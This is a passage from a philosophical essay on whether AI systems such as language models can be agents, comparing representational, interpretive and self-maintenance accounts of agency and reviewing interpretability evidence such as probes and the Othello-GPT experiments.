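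The two accounts disagree about an animal with a navigation system that always guides it back to its birthplace to mate. Price thinks the system does not need to represent a goal, because the movements it guides always have the same function. Ward imagines a single state that makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air. This state would explain how the animal gets home in either case, even if it never navigated anywhere else. Ward's view is stronger, because an animal with only one goal can still pursue it flexibly.

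### A thermostat with more than one way to warm a room

A household thermostat can show what Ward's criterion adds to the minimal account. Suppose an engineer replaces it with a controller that can turn on the same heater, open the blinds or run a heat pump, which draws warmth from outside air and works poorly in severe cold. The controller stores the desired temperature and uses whichever device suits the conditions. The table shows what each system does when the room is at 18 degrees and the setting is 20.

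| Conditions | Heater-only thermostat | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Turns on the heater | Opens the blinds |
| Cloudy, 8° outside | Turns on the heater | Runs the heat pump |
| Night, −20° outside | Turns on the heater | Turns on the heater |
| Sunny, with a broken heater | Closes its switch, but the room stays cold | Opens the blinds |

The thermostat's setting makes a specific causal contribution, since turning the dial up by one degree makes the room about one degree warmer. But it can warm the room only through the heater, so on Ward's criterion it does not represent a warm room. The controller's setting meets both conditions. Any explanation of why the room reaches 20 degrees in such different circumstances has to mention the stored setting that guides all three devices.

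The controller's behaviour alone does not establish this. Another engineer might install three separate thermostats, one for each device, and a switch that uses the weather to select which one works. With every dial at 20, an observer in the room might notice no difference. But this setup has three triggers and no single state that can produce warmth in several ways. Turning one dial to 22 would affect one device, whereas changing the controller's stored setting would affect all three. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions for a similar purpose, to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store information about them.

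### How finely to divide behaviours

Ward's criterion depends on what counts as a different behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute is a different behaviour from beating 90 times, the heart has several ways to circulate blood. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, so it might have several ways to make the muscle contract. The thermostat is harder to exclude than either, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and both actions help keep the room near 20 degrees.

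Ward would decide which differences count by looking at either the purpose of the explanation or the part of the system that responds to the state. Either criterion may exclude the motoneuron. Researchers who study movement rarely care which junctions it used, and the muscle may contract in the same way whichever junctions are active. The second criterion does not exclude the thermostat, because the heater responds differently to "on" and "off".

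Bennett's unity condition handles the thermostat better. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* states it as a requirement that no single mechanistic rule covers the behaviour that the goal explains. The thermostat fails this requirement because one rule covers everything it does. A rule for the controller would have to mention the sun, the outside temperature and the condition of each device. It would grow longer whenever an engineer added a device, while the description "it does what will bring the room to 20 degrees" would stay the same.

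An engineer could still write the controller's longer rule as one enormous table. Bennett accepts that the case for ascribing goals is a matter of degree, though he adds that for some things there is no case at all. Ward's condition probably has to be a matter of degree too. The controller has only three ways to warm a room, far fewer than the ways a hand can grasp objects.

Other philosophers connect directive content with a *tight* link to behaviour. In models that David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who acts on it. A signal counts as directive if the receiver always responds in the same way, and as descriptive if the response varies with the situation. Ward replies that these models assume that the signal is a representation and only determine which kind it is. The two views can be compatible if the tight link is to an outcome.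 For example, an order to shut a gate is tightly linked to the gate being shut, but not to any particular way of shutting it.

Ward admits that her criterion would rule out much of what neuroscientists call motor commands and goals. She thinks this is an advantage, because researchers use the word "represent" too freely. By her criterion, a machine's internal signal does not represent a goal merely because it causes an output.

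### Shea on unity of purpose

So far the controller has had only one goal. Suppose its owner adds a program that opens a window whenever the air becomes stale, while the heating program shuts the window whenever the room cools down. On a cold night the window might repeatedly open and shut, leaving the room both stuffy and chilly. Each program could represent its own goal by Ward's standard, but nothing in the system relates the two goals.

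Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists about representation have largely overlooked this problem. In Shea's terms, purely behavioural accounts describe "outcome-directedness", while accounts based on real internal representations describe "goal-directedness". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also contrasts behavioural and mechanistic approaches to AI, and raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. If all three of the controller's devices broke down, it would still store a setting of 20 degrees, but no one could tell this from its effects on the room.

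For instrumentalists such as Dennett, any agent's goals are automatically somewhat coherent, because a system that constantly undoes its own work shows no pattern of goals. Biologists also assume coherence when they explain an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent. Realists have no such guarantee that a system's goals fit together, and Shea thinks they should also require agents to have mechanisms that keep their goals from undermining one another.

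Shea describes a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants to keep the good opinion of friends, and so avoids gorging. These goals can conflict without making the person irrational, as long as their relative importance stays fairly stable. Someone who embarrassed himself by piling up a plate, and then threw the food away to win back his friends' respect, might end up both hungry and embarrassed. This could happen even if he was very good at working out how to get what he wanted most at each moment.

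The controller could avoid this by giving its goals fixed weights. Suppose it adds 3 penalty points for each degree below 20, and 1 point for each 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide above 1,000. A room at 20 degrees with 1,400 parts per million has a penalty of 4. If opening the window would clear the air but cool the room to 19 degrees, the penalty would fall to 3, so the controller opens it. Now suppose that a degree adds 3 points while the room is warm but 5 once it has cooled. The cool, fresh room would then have a penalty of 5, and the controller would prefer the warm, stale room, which has a penalty of 4. It would shut the window, open it again once the room was warm and stale, and keep alternating.

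The company from List and Pettit's example needs a mechanism of this kind too. A majority of its directors accepts each of the two conditions for building the factory, but if they voted directly on whether to build, Ben and Cara would vote no. The company would then accept both conditions, agree that they are enough, and refuse to build. The directors can prevent this by voting only on the conditions and letting the decision follow from the results.

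Shea thinks the need for coherence mechanisms grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. A plain thermostat has only one goal, so it cannot sacrifice one goal to another, and in that respect it is more coherent than any person. It therefore makes sense for Shea to measure how sophisticated a system's coherence mechanisms are, and not just how coherent its behaviour is.

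This requirement would probably meet Cibralic and Mattingly's demand for parsimony, since it helps to explain why a system with several goals achieves any of them. But a system that fails to meet it may still contain agents. If one program in a house keeps opening a window and another keeps closing it, each may be a very simple agent. Coherence mechanisms would then help to determine whether the whole system is one agent, but its parts could be agents without them.

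### How much coherence people have

People often act against their own goals. Someone sets an alarm for six and goes back to sleep when it rings, or saves for months and then gambles the money away. Shea acknowledges that substantial incoherence is normal in human action. Since people are agents, agency can't require perfectly consistent goals.

Shea's requirement is more modest. He requires only a certain amount of coherence and mechanisms that promote it. People have many such mechanisms. One is intention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with long-term planning. Once a woman has decided to see the dentist on Tuesday, she can stop weighing the visit against other things and arrange the rest of the day around it. People also make promises, keep diaries and put tempting food out of reach.

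Shea deliberately leaves coherence loosely defined and sets no minimum for it. Anyone who denies that a machine is an agent because its goals conflict should therefore check whether people would pass the same test. How often an agent abandons a goal may matter less than whether it can return to it. A dieter who eats a cake can notice the conflict and resume the diet the next day. A system that dropped its goal whenever something distracted it, and had no way to recover it, would have a more serious problem than weak willpower.

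### Modelling what would happen

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one took different actions. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory" and intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

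The proposal draws on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use it to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness. The framework describes organisms as minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o, m)]

Here o is what the organism observes, s is the hidden state of the world, m is the organism's model, and Q is its current estimate of s. The term −log P(o | m) measures how surprising the observation is given the model. The KL term measures how far the organism's estimate is from the best estimate it could make from that observation.

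An animal can reduce its free energy (F) by changing its estimate of where it is or by changing its situation. Suppose its model gives it a 30% chance of being in a hot place. It would feel hot 90% of the time in a hot place and 10% of the time in a cool one, so the overall chance of feeling hot is 34%. If it feels hot but does not change its estimate, F is about 1.64 (using natural logarithms). Raising its estimate to 79% removes the KL term and lowers F to 1.08. If it then moves into the shade, stops feeling hot and updates its estimate again, F falls to 0.42.

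An observer could describe a thermostat in similar terms, because it also acts to remove a mismatch. Beni and Friston therefore reserve human-like agency for systems that can minimise *expected* free energy, which depends on the predicted results of actions they have not yet taken. For such a system, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about. People can have goals in this sense, but Beni and Friston exclude the weather and evolution, although evolution also has a direction that one can describe mathematically.

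The controller shows how Davoody Beni's criterion differs from Ward's. An engineer could give it a fixed table by which it opens the blinds whenever the sun is shining. Or it could predict that in an hour the blinds would bring the room to 19.5 degrees, the heat pump to 20.2 and the heater to 20.5, and so select the heat pump. Both versions can satisfy Ward's criterion, but only the predictive version satisfies Davoody Beni's. If a neighbour built a wall that shaded the window, the version with the table would keep opening the blinds. The predictive version could switch to the heat pump once its model included the wall.

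Counterfactual modelling therefore explains something, but it may be too much to require for every action. A cat that pounces the moment a bird moves, or a driver who brakes suddenly, may not compare possible outcomes first. The proposal is more plausible if an agent only needs to be *able* to make such models. Even then, some very simple devices would qualify as agents. Gładziejewski's toy car with a miniature track tries out different grooves before it sets off, so it has a crude model of what would happen if it used each one.

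Realists also need evidence that the model is in the system and not just in an observer's description of it. The equations above can describe a device even if no part of it corresponds to the predictions. To test for this, an engineer could look in the controller for a state that holds the predicted 19.5 degrees, change it to 20, and check whether the controller now opens the blinds.

### Thresholds and degrees

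An essential property suggests a threshold, since a system either has it or lacks it. But Beni and Friston also propose a graded measure, the "temporal depth" of a system's model, which is how far into the past or future it can infer. A controller that predicts the next hour has less depth than one that predicts tomorrow's weather and warms the house overnight while electricity is cheap. The two ideas are compatible, because a system might need some counterfactual depth to be an agent at all and become more of an agent as its model extends further in time.

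Much recent work on AI agency measures it along several dimensions. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Leonard Dung uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses eight, two of which concern coherence. Structural coherence means that a system's parts cooperate, and temporal coherence means that its earlier and later actions fit together. A system can have one without much of the other, and Crook thinks video recommendation software is an example.

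Systems also differ in the range of actions they can take. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a thermostat can vary only a heater's output, whereas most people can choose among many physical and verbal actions. But having many options is not enough for agency. A panel of coloured lights might have thousands of settings and flash at random without pursuing any goal. Information about what a system *could* do needs to be combined with evidence of what it is trying to bring about. Even that may not be enough. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness, the properties AI researchers have usually emphasised, do not capture everything people want from a concept of agency. It calls for a definition that fits intuitions about agency but that machines can meet without being human-like.

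A single scale can also combine different properties without making that clear. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores an AI system's purpose from 0 to 4. A system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context, and 3 if it keeps it despite distractions. To score 4, it must sustain "endogenous, self-directed agency" across contexts. The steps from 1 to 3 measure how firmly a system holds a goal, while the step to 4 also concerns where the goal came from. A courier who reliably delivers parcels despite distractions might score only 3 because other people set her goals, even though she is clearly an agent.

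If agency has several dimensions, there may be no single ranking of systems from less to more agency. One controller might predict the effects of its actions a week ahead but keep changing how it weighs warmth against fresh air. Another might follow a fixed table and weigh them the same way every day. The first is better at working out how to reach a goal but worse at sticking to one, so neither is simply more of an agent.

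## Agency without internal representations

Ward, Shea and Davoody Beni all look inside a system for states that represent its goals or the results of its actions. Daniel Dennett instead counts a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. Other philosophers tie agency to the way an organism maintains itself. If either approach is right, a system might not need representations to act, and premise 1 of the sceptical argument is in doubt.

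### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires

Dennett described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the physical stance works it out from the voltages in the circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance relies on the program and assumes that the machine runs as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and predicts that it will make the best move available. She can do this without knowing the circuits or the program.

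The same method works for people. Suppose a commuter runs towards a bus as its doors close. An observer first works out what the commuter ought to believe, given where she is and what she can see, and then what she ought to want. The observer concludes that she has seen the bus and wants to catch it, and predicts that she will wave at the driver.

The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, so the beliefs and desires an observer ascribes to it must be coherent. An observer who ascribed to a commuter equally strong desires to catch the bus and to miss it could not predict what she would do. But people are often irrational. A tired chess player may overlook an obvious checkmate, and an observer using the intentional stance would wrongly predict that he will play it. Predicting the mistake requires some knowledge of how attention fails, which belongs to the design stance.

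Dennett thought that the patterns revealed by the intentional stance are real. In *True Believers*, he imagined Martians who can use physics to predict every movement a stockbroker makes while phoning in an order for shares. The Martians miss something real if they don't see that quite different movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett also thought that representations come in later, once the intentional stance works for a system. Researchers can then look inside the system and interpret some of its states as representations, according to how those states regulate its behaviour.

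Much research on LLMs instead looks for internal states that would justify ascribing beliefs to a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) calls this approach "Representationalist". On this approach, having a belief involves having a state that carries information, can affect what the system does, has content that can be true or false, and plays a certain role in the system.

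### A machine that looks up every answer

The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour alone comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side makes only sensible remarks. To keep that side's answers consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each further remark from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

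The machine would give a sensible answer to anything the judge could type, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and he was arguing against behaviourism. But his objection also applies to the intentional stance, since Bertha's nephew could predict the machine's answers by considering what Bertha believes and wants. It applies to physical action as well as conversation. If a robot's camera eyes can register only a limited number of different pictures in an hour, programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every possible sequence of them.

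Block considered the objection that he was simply changing the meaning of "intelligent". He replied with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn of this method stop crediting the man with brilliant chess, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how a performance is produced. Block didn't require machines to think as people do, and he accepted that Martians with very different inner workings could be intelligent. He ruled out only certain ways of producing behaviour. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would show its own intelligence, even though people had built it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

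Nobody could build the machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would need about 10³⁰ answers. At a billion answers a second, writing them would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. People's intuitions about a machine this large may be unreliable. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a similar warning about Searle's Chinese room. They estimate that a person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about 500 million years to do the calculations behind one essay by a model with 175 billion weights.

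The lookup machine is impossible to build, but it still counts against the claim that agency *consists in* predictable behaviour, because a definition should also be right about imaginary cases. Its impossibility does make behaviour better evidence of agency, because any device people could actually build would have to use the same information in many answers. If Bertha's nephew lives in Boston, a practical machine could store this fact once, but the lookup machine's programmers must write it into every conversation where it matters. Sensible answers to a wide range of unexpected questions are therefore a good sign that a system reuses information in this way, which fits List's view that successful explanations are evidence of agency.

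Block's argument does not establish premise 1 either. He thought the machine lacked a "richness" of information processing, perhaps connected with learning and problem-solving, but admitted he could say little about what this was. Someone can agree that inner organisation matters and still deny that it must include representations.

### Agency as something people attribute

Some social theorists, including Timaite and Castelle, also think agency depends on observers, but they focus on how people treat a system. Suppose two hospitals use the same program to assign night shifts. Staff at one hospital argue with the program and blame it for bad weeks, while staff at the other regard its list as the manager's decision. On the social view, the program might be an agent at the first hospital but not at the second. On Dennett's test, it would have the same status at both, because its behaviour is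 equally predictable.

Like PC Therapist, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum impressed people with simple tricks. Block describes how it imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it picked out "father", which ranked above "everybody", and asked what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise reject "social relationism", the view that convention decides which systems deserve which treatment, and insist on examining how a system works.

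The social view is more plausible for statuses that people confer, such as being the chair of a meeting, which depends on the others accepting someone as chair. Being answerable to other people is partly a status of this kind. Being able to act is more like being able to swim, which a person can do whether or not anyone thinks so. Social scientists can study how people come to treat machines as agents without holding that this treatment makes the machines agents.

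### Minimal agency and the bacterium

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for agency in a system's organisation rather than in its representations. They start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, in a particular environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derive the three conditions that Longin adopted.

The first condition is individuality, which means the system must create its own boundary with its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and repairs its own membrane.

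The system must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. Supplying the energy is not necessary, since a gliding bird steers while the wind carries it. Nor is it enough to look at how the system moves. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, but the diver brought about the change from standing to falling. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

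dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and environment each affect the other. The third adds that, during some period T, the system's state changes one of those conditions, p. For the diver, p includes her contact with the cliff. The authors admit that whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice, so the equations alone do not always identify the source.

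The last condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its activity according to norms that come from the system itself. Unlike the law of gravity, which a planet cannot disobey, these norms can be violated. A bacterium can fail to find food, and this is a failure for the bacterium, not just for an observer, because without food it will fall apart.

The table gives the paper's verdicts on five cases. Each verdict applies only to the particular interaction, so a person with a tremor is still an agent in other respects.

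| Case | Is the system an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve the system's own norms? | Is it acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
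| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and then tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards food. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it needs no information about where it is. Its surroundings affect it only as a quantity that rises and falls. It therefore needs neither a map nor a state that represents reaching the food as a goal. But it must compare the present concentration with the recent one, and Cibralic and Mattingly could call the chemical state that makes this comparison possible a representation. Whether the bacterium acts without representations depends on how strict one's account of representation is.

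### Why machines fail these conditions

In full, Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a network of processes that depend on and support one another, each of which would run down if isolated from the rest. The agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. An ordinary robot does not qualify because people build and repair it, and its designers decide what counts as success. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a fixed function, should not serve as a model of agency. This standard excludes the error-minimising systems that Longin admitted. It also excludes AlphaGo Zero, because its developers gave it the aim of winning.

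According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of agency requires metabolic self-maintenance, so artificial systems do not have even minimal agency. The original paper, however, treats life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and suggests that a network of habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain itself. It presents this as an opportunity for robotics.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger shows how hard it is to apply the definition. Its motors need the battery, and the battery stays charged only because the motors take the robot to the dock. These processes support one another, and each would stop without the other. However, the robot's activity doesn't produce its parts. The robot stays intact when its battery is flat, whereas a starving bacterium breaks down. This is a better reason to exclude the robot than the fact that a designer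 gave it the goal of docking, because evolution gave bacteria their way of finding food, and the robot also stops working if it fails to dock.

It is unclear why that difference should matter for action. A violinist whose skill never faded, even without practice, would still be acting when she played. Self-maintenance may explain where an organism's first goals came from, but many human goals have little to do with survival, and people on hunger strike act against it. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that hunger strikers are maintaining a different identity, one of commitments and habits. But the more kinds of identity they allow, the harder it is to exclude every machine in principle.

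### Language models as talking libraries

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They acknowledge that representational theories are much more favorable to these models. If thinking means drawing inferences from representations of the world, a model that reads a forecast of rain can infer that someone should take an umbrella. It hasn't seen the rain, but neither has a person who reads the same forecast. They think such a theory is too liberal because it can easily classify language models as agents. It risks treating any output as an action, which would ignore the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards one by the wind.

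They conclude that LLMs fail two of their conditions completely and one partially. A model is not an individual in the required sense, because people build and maintain it and its own activity does not sustain it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It is only partly the source of its activity, since a prompt starts each response and the next prompt redirects it. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Developers have given models similar aids, including external memory, planning methods, ways of checking their own work, tools, and other models to work with.

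These aids help most with the condition that an agent be the source of its activity. A system that works on a program for hours, writing its own next instructions and changing files as it goes, meets this condition much more fully than a chatbot that answers one question. But the aids do not give the system its own norms or make it sustain itself. On this account, a language model would therefore not be an agent even if it did a job perfectly, although a bacterium that swims badly is one.

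Training complicates the verdict on individuality. If developers train a model on its own successful answers, its past activity helps shape it, much as practice shapes a person's habits. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the developers choose which answers count as successful, and that the model's weights remain intact even if nobody uses it. The first reply is weak because, as noted earlier, the trainers of sniffer dogs also choose what to reward. The second again relies on the idea that an agent must be at risk of falling apart.

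They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. In their vocabulary, a machine carries out *operations*, whose purpose someone else defines, and a person performs *actions*. Both can carry out *tasks*, such as writing a summary. This vocabulary is useful for describing what a model does without calling it an agent, but it assumes their theory and is not further evidence for it. They also think LLMs change human agency. When a person works with a model, the model can help form her intentions as well as carry them out, a combination they call "midtended" agency.

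### The enactivist case against representations

These accounts of agency draw on embodied and enactive approaches to the mind, which explain thought and action through an organism's skilled interaction with its surroundings. Enactivists disagree about how much action can be explained without representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims: that some non-human agents have no representations, that much human action can be explained without them, and that all action can be explained without them.

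The second claim concerns what philosophers call skilled coping, such as driving a familiar route or improvising jazz. The argument for it has three parts. First, explaining such skills by representations burdens the agent with a great deal of information processing and fills the mind with highly specific representations. Second, philosophers have no generally accepted theory of representation and no obvious reason to expect one. Third, behavioural dispositions, together with direct guidance from the situation, can explain the skills without representations. For example, a fielder running for a high ball doesn't have to calculate where it will land. She can reach the right place by adjusting her speed so that the ball's image keeps rising at a steady rate.

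Defenders of the standard theory of action reply that representations need not be conscious or detailed. A musician's intention to play a solo can set off well-practised movements without representing each one. Skilled coping also usually serves some longer-term purpose. The driver on the familiar route is going to work, and explaining why she took that road means mentioning her intention to get there.

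The lack of an agreed theory of representation is weaker evidence against representations than it may seem. Biologists disagree about what a species is, but they don't conclude that there are no species. The argument that representations take resources to build and use is better, because it gives a reason to prefer one explanation of a particular skill to another. It counts most against detailed inner models and much less against a minimal account of representation. A fielder running to catch a ball must still register how fast its image is rising, and a minimalist could call the internal state that does this a representation.

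Radical enactivists extend the argument to all action, which is much harder to defend. Suppose a man buys a warm coat in July for a trip to Norway in January. He has never been to Norway, and the trip may never happen. Nothing around him in July can guide his choice the way the ball guides the fielder. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" in 1994. These problems include reasoning about what is absent, what is abstract and what would have happened if things had been different. The man can rely on a calendar and a weather chart, so an enactivist might reply that the representations are on paper instead of in his head. But he still has to apply a chart about January to what he does in July. The reply also does little to explain how animals, which have no charts, find an efficient way home from an unfamiliar spot.

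Enactivism is most convincing about bodies that respond to what is in front of them, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend machine agency by rejecting premise 1. Language models mostly deal with things that are present in their input only as words, and people use them to plan trips, compare options and write new programs. Representations seem most necessary for tasks like these. A robot that keeps its balance on rough ground fits the enactivist account better than a chatbot.

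### Measuring intelligence without representations

*Rethinking intelligence* argues against requiring LLMs to have representations to count as intelligent, though it does not address agency. It responds to an argument, inspired by Fred Dretske, that real intelligence requires mental representations whose content helps cause behaviour. On that view, studying only a model's inputs and outputs can never show that it is intelligent.

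The paper argues against both parts of the requirement. It first argues that mental representation is a scientifically problematic concept, so making intelligence depend on it makes intelligence problematic too, and that several definitions of intelligence scientists already use don't mention it. The paper also draws on Egan's view that the content people ascribe to a state depends partly on their explanatory purposes. If content never causes behaviour, a definition of intelligence that requires it to would imply that even people aren't intelligent. This second argument depends on the premise that content never causes behaviour, which Shea's account of content gives some reason to doubt.

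Instead, the paper suggests judging intelligence by criteria such as behavioural success, the complexity of the mechanism and the conditions under which a system learns. LLMs do well on many tasks, but the paper considers them less intelligent than people in important respects, because they need far more examples than children do and learn less flexibly. The criteria also give a sensible result for Block's lookup machine, which behaves perfectly but uses a simple method and learns nothing.

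However, none of these criteria covers whether a system is trying to bring anything about. AlphaFold would do well on them, although it only predicts and categorises. Adapting the criteria to agency would require adding a test for having a goal. That test would have to rely on patterns of behaviour (as Dennett's does), self-maintenance, or an internal state that represents the goal.

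## How current language models and AI agents fare against each criterion

An internal state that represents a goal is easier to look for in a neural network than in a brain, because researchers can read every number the network calculates, change any of them and run the same input again. They have used this access to search language models for states that represent board positions, places, facts and, less often, goals.

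### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The network's weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every input. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some variable from the activations alone.

Suppose a model's activations were only two numbers, and researchers wanted to know whether those numbers carry information about rain in a story. A simple linear probe might double the first number, subtract the second and output "rain" if the result is above zero. For the activations (3, 1), the result is 5, so the probe outputs "rain". If the probe is usually right about new stories, the activations carry that information.

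*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to be cautious about probes. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network's activations, and even when the information is in the activations, the network may not use it.

Researchers can address the second problem with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. In the example, they could shift the activations from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which would change the probe's result to −5, or "no rain". If the model had been about to give the story's hero an umbrella and now gives him sunglasses, the original state helped to produce the umbrella. This still doesn't prove that the state stands for rain. Krakauer and Ramsey's objection about brain cells also applies to the model, since a mere causal link between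 the text and the umbrella would give the same result.

Participants in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* make a related complaint that most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, does not deal with misrepresentation. Researchers normally train a probe on the correct answers, so if it reads "rain" from a story about a sunny day, they count this as the probe's mistake, although the network may have got the story wrong. The network's output can help show which was mistaken. If it has the hero open an umbrella in the sunshine, the network probably did represent rain.

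### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game records, each only a list of moves such as F5, D6, C3. The model learned to predict the next move without receiving the rules or a picture of the board.

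Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that up to 99.99% of the moves predicted by Li and colleagues' Othello model were legal. To check whether the model had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the possible games. When this version was tested on games with any of the four openings, 99.98% of the moves it predicted were legal.

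The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. However, a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a disc with its colour changed. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. In effect, the edit had made the model misrepresent the game. Memorised sequences cannot explain the new predictions, because the list of moves had not changed.

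The original probes were fairly powerful, so they might have computed some of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt later in 2023. They found that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than the colours. Researchers can therefore miss a representation if they look only for the variable they expect.

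In 2024, Lin and colleagues found signs that the model gets from the board to its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models in general develop structures that work like human understanding, in the sense of seeing connections, but differ from people in relying on many mechanisms side by side. This work complicates the picture but doesn't overturn it, because Ramsey's job description challenge depends on whether a system uses the board state, and using it through thousands of rules still counts.

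### Yetman's case against pure memorisation

Yetman uses these results to argue against the view that language models only retrieve patterns stored during training, which would make them a less exact version of Block's lookup machine. A lookup table can return only what is already in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13, and a table of Othello sequences would have no entries for the missing quarter of the games.

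His second example is a colour-naming experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, 60 examples that paired colour codes with names, such as (255, 165, 0) with "orange", then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. In another version, they rotated the whole set of colours, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, even though memorised pairs would not have helped. When they shuffled the names at random, which also destroyed the relations, it scored 13%.

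A defender of the memorisation view can propose a lookup table that also matches inputs similar to the stored ones. For example, a translation program might group words by their pairs of letters. If it has stored the French *chaton* for "kitten", it also gives *chaton* for "kitty", which shares "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that such groups are themselves representations of features of the input. He is right that the program no longer just looks up answers, but its groups represent spelling, not kittens. He deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text. His argument therefore defeats the claim that language models have no representations, but a sceptic can still say that they have none of the kind that agents need.

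According to Yetman, a state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use this information. Using the information must enable behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. These conditions cover only descriptive representations, so meeting them does not show whether a system has goals.

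Unusually, he does not require that a representation be capable of error. He imagines a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right. A driver who never leaves the highways would do as well with it as with a perfect map, so a wrong map need not cause failure. But the map is still wrong about the side streets, and its errors explain where the driver would get lost if she left the highway, so the possibility of error is still part of what makes it a map.

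### Good predictions from bad maps

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested a larger, messier world than Othello by training models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn of a journey almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when they faced unlikely though possible detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

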